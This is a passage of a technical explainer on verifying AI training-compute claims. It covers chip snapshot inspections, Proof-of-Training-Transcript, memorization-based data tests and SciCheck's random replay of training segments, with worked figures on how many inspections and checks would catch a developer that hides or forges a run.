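Here *q* is the chance that inspecting a randomly chosen chip reveals the run. To perform *H* operations in *T* days, the developer needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, in this case 314, or 0.314 percent of its stock. A chip reveals the run only if it took part and logged a snapshot. At an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance that a chip logs none in 30 days is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So *q* is 95 percent of 0.314 percent, or 0.298 percent. The chance that *n* inspections all find nothing is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 10 percent at *n* = 771. The last factor spreads those inspections over the year, which gives about 63 per monitoring period.

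Shavit gives the number of inspections per year for runs and chip stocks of various sizes:

| Threshold *H* | Chips needed to finish in a year | Stock of 1,000 | Stock of 100,000 | Stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

At a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors check just under 1 percent of the chips each year.

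A snapshot from the first *H* operations proves nothing, because the developer could have stopped there. The 90 percent therefore applies only to runs of at least 2*H*. To catch runs from 10^25 FLOP upward, where the European presumption begins, the verifier must set *H* to half that figure, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. But the formula also assumes that every chip runs at peak speed. At the example run's 40 percent utilization, a hidden run takes 2.5 times as many chip-days, which makes it easier to find.

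If the developer of the example run owned 100,000 chips, 16 percent of them would have taken part in the run, and nearly all of those would have logged a snapshot after the first 10^25 FLOP. Inspecting only 14 chips would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

Changing the number of chips used for a run does little to help the developer avoid detection. If it uses fewer chips for longer, inspectors are less likely to pick one of them in any given month, but they have more months in which to do it. Shavit finds that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

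Several developers could each contribute a few chips to a secret run. To prevent this, an international verifier would have to treat all the chips in the world as one stock. Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates about 232,000 inspections a year for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

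His assumed stock, equal to 30 million H100s, was a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The required number of inspections depends on the stock's total computing power, *a* × *C*, so it doesn't matter that many of these chips aren't H100s. A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would require about 154,000 inspections a year, or 154 inspectors. These figures are rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while Shavit uses 16-bit speeds, and because most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

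Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grows that much during 2026, the same calculation gives about 400 inspectors at the end of the year, or about 800 to catch runs from 10^25 FLOP upward. With *H* set to 10^26, it gives only about 40. A fixed threshold therefore requires more inspectors every year, while raising the threshold with the largest runs keeps the number manageable.

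### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

This scheme fails if the developer can forge a transcript. A crude forger could claim that the snapshot shows a model's random starting weights and that training had not begun. A more capable one might construct a false run, with different data, that ends at the same weights. Shavit calls a procedure that would rule out such forgeries a Proof-of-Training-Transcript. He defines what it would have to achieve but doesn't claim to have one.

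The procedure consists of rules for how the developer trains and reports, and a test that the verifier runs. It has to meet these conditions:

- The test accepts a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The test takes at most *J* in computing time.
- A forger who has the true transcript and spends less than *F* in computing time can't produce a substantially different one that the test accepts with a probability above 1 − δ₂.

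A transcript is substantially different if it adds or removes more than a set number of training examples, or if its settings are more than a set distance from the true ones. Under this definition, δ₂ is the minimum chance of catching a forgery, so the verifier wants δ₂ to be high, *J* to be small compared with the training run, and *F* to be as large as possible.

This is harder than proving ownership because the forger is now the developer rather than a thief. The developer has the true record and might be willing to spend twice the cost of a forbidden run to hide it, so *F* has to be well above the cost of the original run. Proof-of-Learning only has to make forgery as expensive as training, and nobody had proved even that.

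Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate the starting weights of every run from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that the verifier can regenerate the weights and compare. A 256-bit seed allows 2^256 starting points, a tiny share of the values that billions of weights can take, so partly trained weights won't be among them. This stops a developer from presenting a partly trained model as a random start, or one long run as several short ones. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid honest fine-tuning of an existing model unless the developer could supply that model's transcript too.

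Another difficulty is that the verifier has a snapshot of only one chip's share of the weights, so a forger could look for a false run that matches this share and differs elsewhere. Shavit thinks, but does not prove, that this is probably as hard as forging a run that matches all the weights, as long as the share includes parts of more than one layer. The forger would need invented data that produce the right inputs and gradients for those parts while the loss falls believably. If the forger invented the surrounding layers, they would need a plausible training history as well.

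The developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run, so the verifier can keep some of them secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. This may deter a cautious developer from submitting a false transcript, even if no single test is provably secure.

### Committing to data and settings before training

Before the run begins, the developer commits to the settings and the training batches, and the chip's firmware logs the hash to show that the commitment came before the snapshots. This prevents a forger from starting with a snapshot and working backward to data that would produce it. The forger would have to choose false data before knowing what weights it must produce or when the firmware, which picks the moment at random, will record them. Committing to false data and then training on the real data would also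 fail, because the false data wouldn't produce the weights in the snapshot.

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues have the developer commit at the end of each pass through the data. At that point the developer does not yet know which segments the verifier will choose, but it already knows the weights that a false record would have to reach.

A developer that changes its data mix during training, as Meta's team did, can't keep to a list of batches fixed on the first day. It could instead commit to each stretch of data shortly before using it. This gives somewhat weaker protection because the developer already knows the current weights when it commits. However, the developer still can't know which weights the next snapshot will capture.

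Advance commitment is hardest to apply to reinforcement learning, where the training examples don't exist before the run. Developers could perhaps commit to the prompts, the random seed and the program that scores the answers, and the trusted cluster could generate the text again during the replay. But the model generates one token at a time, and a rounding difference that changes one token can change everything after it. Unless the replay were exact, the verifier would have to accept the developer's recorded text, which the developer could not have committed to before the run. A verifier can't ignore this part of training, because it counts toward California's threshold.

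### Costs

Shavit lists three sources of ongoing overhead: pausing to save snapshots and checkpoints, storing transcripts until the verifier has inspected them, and the replays. He expects all three to grow in proportion to the developer's total compute but doesn't estimate their size. He argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent, and that the history of arms control suggests very strict verification can make parties less likely to comply.

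Even at one snapshot per chip every ten days, snapshots could slow a large run, because its chips work in lockstep and when one freezes, the others may have to wait. The example run's 16,000 chips would take 1,600 snapshots a day, or one every 54 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for half a second, the developer would lose about 1 percent of its computing time. Halving the snapshot rate would halve that loss, but the chance that a chip logs a snapshot within a month would fall from 95 to 78 percent, so inspectors would have to check about a fifth more chips. For large runs, the lower rate seems worth the extra inspections.

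### Trust in the firmware and the cluster

The verifier has to be sure that the firmware logs the weights. Chips would run only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and the chipmaker would sign only versions that take snapshots. The chips would also have to reject older versions that don't. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. But a signature gives little assurance if the chipmaker is helping the developer, as one government might suspect of a rival. Shavit suggests open designs for the chips' security components, so that outsiders can look for back doors. Su and colleagues note that AI workloads in trusted hardware still face risks from the chip's internal design and the host computer. They call hardware attestation, in which a chip provides electronic evidence of what it is running, "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

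The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different parts of memory. It could copy the region that the developer names, along with the compiled code, and the verifier could later check that the weights were there. A more intrusive option is to let chips run only code that a trusted server has approved in advance.

The trusted cluster may be even harder to arrange. The verifier must trust it to compute correctly and the developer must trust it not to leak anything, even if the two are rival governments. Shavit suggests that each type of chip may need its own cluster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

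### Unmonitored chips and small runs

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish these jobs from training. Until someone finds one, some chips will need an exemption, and the guarantee will cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor. This gap is serious because 16,000 exempt chips would be enough for the example run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still treated proving that a large workload is not AI as an open problem. Chips that serve a finished model to users are easier to handle because the verifier can trace the weights in their memory to a known training run.

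Older chips leave another gap. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold when Shavit was writing lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s alone, according to Epoch AI's estimates, and the example run would need fewer than one in 200 of them. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about upgrades. They describe a tamper-resistant processor that works alongside an AI chip and could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory. They think developing and testing one version would probably take less than two years, after which it could be added to existing chips.

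Developers would also have to keep transcripts for small runs. One chip's share of the weights doesn't show how large the model was or how long training lasted, so the verifier can't dismiss a snapshot as harmless without a matching transcript. Since the developer doesn't know which chips inspectors will pick, it has to keep a transcript of everything it trains on monitored chips. For a company that runs many experiments, this may be a greater burden than recording one large run. Shavit suggests exempting chips whose connections are too limited for large-scale training, but inspectors would then need a way to confirm afterward how the developer had connected them.

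The developer could do some of the replay work in its own data center, recomputing extra checkpoints between two stored ones when the verifier asks for them. A small trusted cluster would then only have to check properties such as whether the loss falls from one checkpoint to the next. Shavit also calls for tests that need less compute than a replay. These would establish only a few facts about a run and lead to a replay if something looks wrong.

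## Testing training-data samples against checkpoints

In the same year that Shavit called for a test that needs less compute than replay, he co-wrote a paper proposing a first one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a language model is briefly better at predicting text from its latest training steps than text it has never seen. A verifier with two consecutive checkpoints and a small sample of the data used between them can look for this effect by measuring how well each checkpoint predicts the sample, without repeating any training.

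Choi and colleagues aim for what they call Proof-of-Training-Data, a narrower version of Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript that covers the data but not the settings. They don't claim to have reached this goal. Their tests work against every attack they tried from the earlier literature, but they expect others to find new attacks.

### The memorization score

The test starts from a score for a single training example *d* at a checkpoint *W*:

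*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

The unseen examples come from a validation set, which is text that the developer held back from training. A high score means that the model predicts *d* better than it predicts unseen text on average. By itself this proves little, because some text is simply easy to predict. The verifier therefore looks at how much the score changed over the segment:

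Δ(*d*, *i*) = *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) − *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *W*ᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment *i*, and *W*ᵢ₋₁ is the one before it.

Suppose that the average loss on unseen passages falls from 2.50 to 2.48 over a segment, while the loss on one passage from the segment falls from 2.60 to 2.52. The passage's score rises from −0.10 to −0.04, so Δ is +0.06. The passage has a higher loss than the unseen average at both checkpoints, but its loss fell by 0.08, compared with 0.02 for unseen text. A difference like this on one passage could be chance, so the verifier needs to test many passages.

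### What 1 percent of a segment shows

Suppose a segment contains 100,000 passages. The verifier picks 1,000 of them at random and takes 1,000 unseen passages for comparison. It calculates Δ for all 2,000 and finds the cutoff below which a tenth of the unseen passages fall.

If the developer trained on the whole segment, nearly all the sampled passages improved more than unseen text did, so very few, say 5, fall below the cutoff. If the developer skipped half the segment, about 500 of the sampled passages are unseen, and about a tenth of those fall below the cutoff, bringing the total to a little over 50.

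This gives an upper bound on κ, the share of the segment that the developer skipped:

κ ≤ (share of sampled passages below the cutoff) / (share of unseen passages below the cutoff)

The bound holds because the skipped passages alone put κ × 10 percent of the sample below the cutoff. Any other passages that land there only raise the bound. With the invented numbers, the verifier would expect these results:

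| Share of the segment skipped | Sampled passages below the cutoff, out of 1,000 | Upper bound on the share skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5% |
| 5% | about 10 | about 10% |
| 50% | about 53 | about 53% |
| 95% | about 95 | about 95% |

A sample of 1,000 passages easily exposes a developer that skipped half the segment, but it is too small to reliably distinguish the first two rows. Their expected counts are 5 and about 10, so the observed counts could easily come out in the reverse order by chance. With 5,000 passages, the expected counts are 25 and about 49, and a reversal would be rare.

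A high bound gives the verifier a reason to replay the segment. It doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, since the model may have learned little from some of the passages.

### The experiments

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps, just under one pass through the data, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI has published these models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data, so outsiders can run the test on them.

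On average, GPT-2's memorization score for each segment of training data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that segment, and then gradually fell. The pattern disappeared when the experimenters compared the checkpoints with the same data in a different order. The pattern also appeared in a run that passed through the data twice, in a new order each time.

The effect was clearer in larger models, and in the 1-billion-parameter model it was visible with just 0.1 percent of the data. The effect weakened late in training, when the learning rate is low. Near the end of the 70-million-parameter run, seen and unseen passages were hard to tell apart, but the largest model still showed a clear difference.

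To test the bound on skipped data, Choi and colleagues left out 0, 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data in a GPT-2 segment and sampled 1 percent of the data, with 20 random seeds. The bound stayed low for honest segments and consistently separated them from segments with even small omissions. It also worked for the two larger Pythia models but was too loose to be useful for the smallest. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the bound for an honest segment was only about 5 percent even when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart.

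### Exposing checkpoints that no training produced

The strongest argument for keeping data along with the weights comes from an attack in which the forger makes up checkpoints. The experimenters trained GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, then filled the gap to the final weights with blends of the two:

*W* = *a* · *W*_final + (1 − *a*) · *W*₅

As *a* rises from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from the fifth checkpoint to the finished model. Many small steps along this line avoid the sudden jump in the weights that Proof-of-Learning is designed to detect. The forger can also choose the values of *a* so that the loss on validation text falls as smoothly as in a real run. A verifier with only the checkpoints could not easily detect the forgery. The memorization test exposed the blends using 1 percent of the data, because they didn't predict the data from their supposed segments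 any better than the neighboring checkpoints did.

A forger could fix this by briefly training each blend on the data it is supposed to have seen. That would move the weights further, which might be noticeable. Doing this for all the data would also take about as much compute as honest training, so it wouldn't help a developer that wants to claim work it never did.

The data also helps to expose a record that a forger has spliced together from two runs to hide the early part of the second. Proof-of-Learning relies on the jump in the weights to find the splice. In an honest run, a checkpoint still predicts text from several segments earlier slightly better than unseen text. In this experiment, the splice came after the ninth checkpoint, and later checkpoints abruptly lost this advantage on all text from before the splice. Samples from old segments therefore remain useful for testing later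 checkpoints.

### Deriving the seed from the data

The tests described so far check whether checkpoints fit a dataset, but a forger could try to find a different dataset that also leads to the same final weights. A forger who knows the current weights can construct or reorder training examples so that their gradients push the weights in a chosen direction. The forger can also start from weights close to the target, because the statistical test for random starting weights in Proof-of-Learning is loose enough to allow this.

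Choi and colleagues block both methods by taking the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. The developer calculates the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

*H* is a cryptographic hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer picks the last term, *r*, a 32-bit number that allows several experiments on the same data. Publicly known random-number generators turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order become the validation set, so the developer can't pick a convenient one.

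In Shavit's proposal, a short seed fixed only the starting weights. When the seed depends on the data, changing one bit of one example produces different starting weights and an unrelated data order. A forger can then no longer tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it trains on that example, because the forger must fix the whole dataset before finding out when the example will come up.

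The verifier then has to check that the developer followed the prescribed order. For a given checkpoint, it estimates the median Δ across randomly chosen training examples and counts how many examples from the assigned segment are above that median. If the developer did not follow the order, each example has a 50 percent chance of being above the median, and a count of 550 or more out of 1,000 would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The verifier can also combine the evidence from many checkpoints.

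Recomputing the seed requires only the hashes of the examples, so the developer can delete most of the text and still allow this check. If the example run's data came in passages of 8,192 tokens, the roughly 1.8 billion hashes would fill about 59 gigabytes.

A forger could still try one seed after another until training on a false dataset happens to end at the right weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible. Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of just 20 units has 2.4 × 10^18 possible orderings, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them, so reaching a particular one would take an enormous number of complete training runs. The argument fails for simple linear models, where every start leads to the same solution. It also assumes that the orderings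 are far apart in the space of weights, which the paper doesn't prove.

Developers that add data in stages can derive a new seed for each batch of new data, provided the batch is too large for anyone to search through its possible orders. This would suit runs like Meta's, where the data mix changed during training. Reinforcement learning poses the same problem here as it does for Shavit's advance commitments, so Choi and colleagues exclude it and other online training from their scheme.

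### The full procedure and its cost

The complete procedure combines these tests with replay:

1. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint matches the finished model, recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights.
2. For every segment, it samples about 1 percent of the examples, tests the data order and calculates the bound on skipped data.
3. It looks for sudden changes in validation loss and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
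4. It replays the suspicious segments, along with a few chosen at random.

The memorization tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run, not counting replay. For each segment, the verifier measures the losses of the sampled examples at two checkpoints. At the later checkpoint, it also measures the losses of equally large samples from the validation set and from the training data as a whole. Each of these four measurements covers a sample the size of 1 percent of the segment's data. Measuring a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, because there is no backward pass, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 percent.

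For the example run, 1.3 percent is about 21 hours on the original 16,000 chips. In that time, the verifier could replay 12 of the run's 937 full segments, while the memorization tests cover all 937.

Testing a run of this size could take much less computation, because the tests' accuracy depends on the number of passages sampled, not on their share of the data. In the GPT-2 experiment, 1 percent of a segment was about 4.9 million tokens. The example run's segments contain 16 billion tokens each, so a sample of the same size would be 0.03 percent of a segment, and testing the entire run would take less than an hour. This assumes that a single passage leaves as strong a trace when batches are this large, which someone would have to measure first.

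### Data left out of the record

The memorization test can't detect training data that the developer never declared, because the verifier has no copy to measure. Experimenters secretly enlarged one GPT-2 segment by 50 percent with more web text, or by 5 percent with code, and a memorization test with a 1 percent sample found nothing unusual. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also found that the test doesn't reliably detect added data.

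The other parts of the procedure did better. The weights moved noticeably further in the altered segment, and a replay with only the declared data ended much further from the recorded weights than honest replays did. Replay also detected a smaller addition, of about 3 percent, in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

This weakness matters for compute claims because a developer that wants to stay below a threshold has to leave data out of its declaration. Suppose the developer of the example run declares only half the examples in each batch. The memorization tests would all pass, since the model did train on the declared half. No segment's weight change would be an outlier either, because the developer altered every segment in the same way. But any replay would use the wrong gradients, so replaying even one randomly chosen segment should reveal the deception. Choi and colleagues include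 random segments in the procedure for this reason.

If the developer instead concentrates the undeclared data in a few segments, random replay may miss them, but large additions tend to show up in the weight changes. The paper leaves open the possibility that the developer might hide this by secretly lowering the learning rate in those segments. The developer could also replace declared examples with undeclared ones, which keeps the amount of training constant, but the memorization test would then detect the missing declared examples.

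A modest addition of data to a small number of segments can still escape both tests. If the developer adds 10 percent more data to 10 of the 937 segments, a verifier that replays 20 segments at random has only about a 19 percent chance of picking any of those 10. This gap is serious for someone worried about copyrighted texts or a hidden backdoor, but it hardly matters for a compute claim, because total compute rises by only about 0.1 percent.

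The test is also weak against the attack that Su and colleagues used on Proof-of-Learning, in which a contractor does all the declared work but subtly alters the updates. They built a version of the memorization test for fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, and 86 percent of the attacks succeeded, the same share as with no test. The model still learned the declared data from the tampered updates, so its memorization looked normal. A verifier that wants to check how the developer trained, and not only how much, still needs replay.

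### Does the effect hold in larger models?

The largest model in the 2023 experiments had 1/400 as many parameters as the model in the example run. Most evidence from larger models comes from research with other aims, and it generally supports the idea that data a model has recently trained on leaves a measurable trace.

How far apart the checkpoints can be depends partly on how quickly this trace fades. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted copies of documents into the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, and compared the model with a control that never received them. After 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 68 percent of the peak measured effect remained, falling to 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000 steps and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. The true shares are lower, because the first measurement came on average 495 steps after the model saw the document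 and so missed the peak. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorization, shows the same rise and decline for texts repeated 256 times.

An interval of 1,000 steps, as in the example run, therefore seems comfortably short. At 5,000 steps, passages from the start of a segment would have lost more than half their effect by the next checkpoint, although the most recent ones would have lost little. The verifier could partly make up for this loss by testing a larger sample.

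Late segments probably need larger samples too. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which covers all sizes of Pythia, found that a training example has a stronger immediate effect early in the run than later. This agrees with the weak results near the end of the smallest model's training. According to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), how well a finished model retains each batch seems to depend largely on the optimizer settings and can be calculated in advance. A verifier might use this calculation to check whether the declared settings fit the model.

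### Training order in finished models

Even a finished model retains a faint trace of the order in which it saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses this trace to check whether one model derives from another. The researchers measure how well a model predicts passages from a known training run and correlate the results with the passages' positions in that run. Because some passages are harder to predict than others, they first subtract the score that an unrelated model gives each passage.

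The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can distinguish them from chance. With 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each, the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong by chance was about 10^−184 for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model still showed a significant correlation with the order of its first pass through the data, though detecting it took 256 million tokens of text.

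The method also revealed an apparent error in a published training record, without needing an intermediate checkpoint. The documentation for one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which researchers often use to study training, states that duplicates were removed from its training data. However, the model showed no correlation with the order of that dataset and a very strong correlation with the order of the version that still contained duplicates.

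Testing whether the finished model's accuracy on each passage correlates with the declared training order could help a verifier when the developer has deleted its intermediate checkpoints. A correlation would show that the model came from a run that used the declared data in roughly the declared order, but not how much other data the developer used. The test also assumes that the developer shuffled the data at random. A forger with the finished weights could fake the correlation by ranking passages by how well the model predicts them and claiming that ranking as the training order. Deriving the shuffle seed from the data would prevent this, because the forger could no longer choose the order.

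Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to reveal their data disclose the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. Researchers may also find other traces of training order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned in six stages, its internal activations for material from different stages lined up in the order of training.

### Scattered examples and complete batches

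The memorization and order tests measure each passage separately, so the developer can keep only a random sample of passages from each segment, as long as it records their positions. To replay a segment, however, the verifier needs every example from every batch in the original order, because each gradient is an average over the whole batch and each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Even if the developer has kept 99 percent of each batch, the replay will give the wrong weights.

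Suppose the developer of the example run keeps 1 percent of its data, or 150 billion tokens. If it keeps scattered passages, it will have about 160 million tokens from each segment. The verifier can then look for skipped data throughout the run but can't replay any segment. If the developer keeps complete segments instead, it can keep nine. The verifier can replay those nine and detect undeclared data in them, but has no data for testing the other 928. Keeping both kinds of sample would take about 2 percent of the data and cover much more than either does alone.

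In both cases, the developer has to commit to all its data and checkpoints before anyone selects the sample. Otherwise, it could train only on the selected passages. The memorization test needs only the weights from the checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, not the optimizer state.

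## SciCheck: choosing segments at random and deleting the rest

A verifier who replays only a sample of the segments never uses most of the stored checkpoints. In SciCheck, the developer deletes the unneeded checkpoints during training, as soon as a random draw determines which segments the verifier will check. Nguyen and colleagues designed the scheme for scientists who check one another's models and tested it only on very small networks, but the same reasoning about sampling applies to a run of any size.

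### Commit, draw, keep, delete

Before training, the developer posts a blueprint to a ledger, a public record that nobody can alter. The blueprint fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure for one run. The developer can experiment freely before posting it. If the verifier rejects the run, the blueprint and the verdict both stay on the ledger, so the developer can't secretly keep submitting runs until one passes.

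The developer then trains in epochs, each a full pass over the data, and the check works as follows:

1. For each segment, the developer saves a full checkpoint at the start, the list of examples in each batch, and the weights at the end.
2. At the end of the epoch, it hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root on the ledger.
3. A random number that did not exist before the root was published, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier will check.
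4. The developer keeps the records of those segments and deletes the others.
5. The verifier checks the kept records against the root, replays each segment and measures the error.

The error compares the replay with the distance that the weights moved:

error = ‖replayed end − recorded end‖ / ‖replayed end − recorded start‖

A perfect replay gives an error of 0. If the developer did no training and recorded the same weights at the start and the end, the error is 1. The verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it found when replaying segments of its own run.

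The draw must come after the commitment, and the developer must not be able to repeat it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a related scheme for fine-tuning, warn that the protection fails if the developer can choose among several commitments or several random numbers after seeing the results. If a false record has a 5 percent chance of passing, a developer that prepared 50 versions of the commitment, differing only in a meaningless detail, would have a better than 90 percent chance that at least one passed. Xia and colleagues therefore fix the source of randomness in advance and use the first number it produces after the auditor has acknowledged the commitment.

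### How many segments to check

Suppose that a share *s* of the segments is false and that every false segment fails when the verifier replays it. The first segment drawn is genuine with probability 1 − *s*. Since the verifier never draws the same segment twice, each genuine draw leaves fewer genuine segments, and the next draw is slightly more likely to hit a false one. The probability that all *k* draws are genuine is therefore at most

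(1 − *s*)^*k*

To have at least a 95 percent chance of catching the developer, the verifier needs (1 − *s*)^*k* ≤ 0.05, or

*k* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *s*)

The last two columns of the table apply this to the example run, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| False share of segments | Checks for 95% detection | Share of the run replayed | Time on the original hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.5% | 8 hours |
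| 30% | 9 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 3% | 2 days |
| 5% | 59 | 6% | 4 days |
| 1% | 299 | 32% | 21 days |

When the share *s* of false segments is small, the verifier needs roughly 3/*s* checks. The bound slightly overstates the number needed when the verifier draws a large part of the run. If 9 of the example run's 937 full segments are false, 265 checks are enough.

A verifier that only wants to know whether a developer overstated its compute can ignore the bottom rows of the table. A developer that skips 1 percent of the segments inflates its claim by about 1 percent, while the European Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent, and more checks also produce more false alarms.

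The required number of checks depends on the false share and hardly at all on the number of segments, so shorter segments reduce the compute needed for verification. If the developer of the example run saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, 29 checks would take about five hours instead of two days. The developer would have to write ten times as many checkpoints, but it would delete most of them soon afterwards. Shorter segments also allow a tighter tolerance.

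Penalties can replace some of the checks. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the contractor pays a deposit that it loses if a check fails, and the deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. In their million-step example, replaying 25 of the 500 segments requires a deposit of about $490. Replaying only 5 cuts the added computation from 14.3 to 3.1 percent but raises the deposit to about $2,440. A regulator with large fines could similarly run fewer checks on a company that weighs costs and benefits, but a government hiding a military project might not care about the fine.

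### The experiment

Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: one that classifies particle-physics data, one that tells cats from dogs, and one that reconstructs handwritten digits. Each developer's run lasted 25 epochs, and the verifier replayed 10 segments of 50 steps. To fabricate part of a run, the researchers stopped training early and recorded the last genuine checkpoint repeatedly for the remaining steps.

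| Fabricated share | Predicted to pass, at most | Accepted in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of network. The highest figure comes from the cat-and-dog classifier, for which 22 of 45 runs passed the replay check even though a tenth of each run was fabricated. In 21 of these, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment, which is somewhat more than would usually happen by chance. In the remaining run, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped. The developer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, below the network's tolerance of 0.65.

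The bound doesn't cover this last case, because it assumes that every false segment fails. For the cat-and-dog classifier, GPU rounding differences pushed the tolerance as high as 0.84 in some runs. At that level, a developer could skip much of every segment and still pass. A verifier therefore can't make up for a loose tolerance by drawing more segments.

The fabrication was also crude, since the recorded weights never changed. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger or test forgers who design records to pass replay. They randomly chose the segments at the start of each run, but this did not affect the results because the simulated cheaters ignored which segments were chosen.

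Deleting the segments that were not chosen reduced the developer's peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For the particle-physics network with 300,000 parameters, it fell from 2.3 gigabytes to 140 megabytes.

The whole verification still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Nearly all of that time went into a second test, in which the verifier trains its own reference model, records statistics about the gradients at every step, and checks whether the developer's reported statistics look similar. For the same particle-physics network, retraining took 25 seconds and verification took 52 seconds, including 0.4 seconds to replay the ten segments.

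A verifier of compute claims could drop the statistical test. Replay alone gave the same verdicts as both tests together for two of the three kinds of network, and did slightly better for the third. Given one honest run and one fabricated run with copied statistics, the best detector picked out the fabricated one at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A reference model would also be far too expensive for a large run. The verifier would still need some honest segments to set the tolerance, but it could get them from a short run, as Su and colleagues do.

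### When the draws run out

The bound holds only if the developer can't see any draws before it has committed to the entire run. SciCheck violates this condition by revealing a fixed total of *k* draws one epoch at a time. Once all *k* have appeared, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

On average, the last of *k* random draws falls *k*/(*k* + 1) of the way through the run, which leaves the final 9 percent unchecked with 10 draws and the final 3 percent with 29. If the developer only skips work in that stretch, its compute claim is off by just a few percent. But it could also train on large amounts of undeclared data and record the result as the declared final steps, and no replay would reveal this.

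Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently, with a probability of *k* divided by the number of segments. For 29 expected checks in the example run, that probability is about 3 percent. The developer then can't use earlier draws to predict later ones, and could still be checked at the last step. The number of checks varies, usually between about 19 and 40, but this hardly affects detection. If 94 of the 937 segments are false, the chance of missing them all is still about 5 percent.

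### One chain from the first weights to the finished model

Even if every segment in the record is genuine, the record may belong to a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck as described doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. A developer hiding a run above a legal threshold could train a second, smaller model honestly, commit to its checkpoints, and release the large model under the same name, and every replay would succeed.

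The remedy is to check that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. The verifier can check the whole run using only the hashes, which the developer keeps even after deleting the checkpoints. Each pair of hashes must match exactly, with no tolerance, because both should come from the same saved weights.

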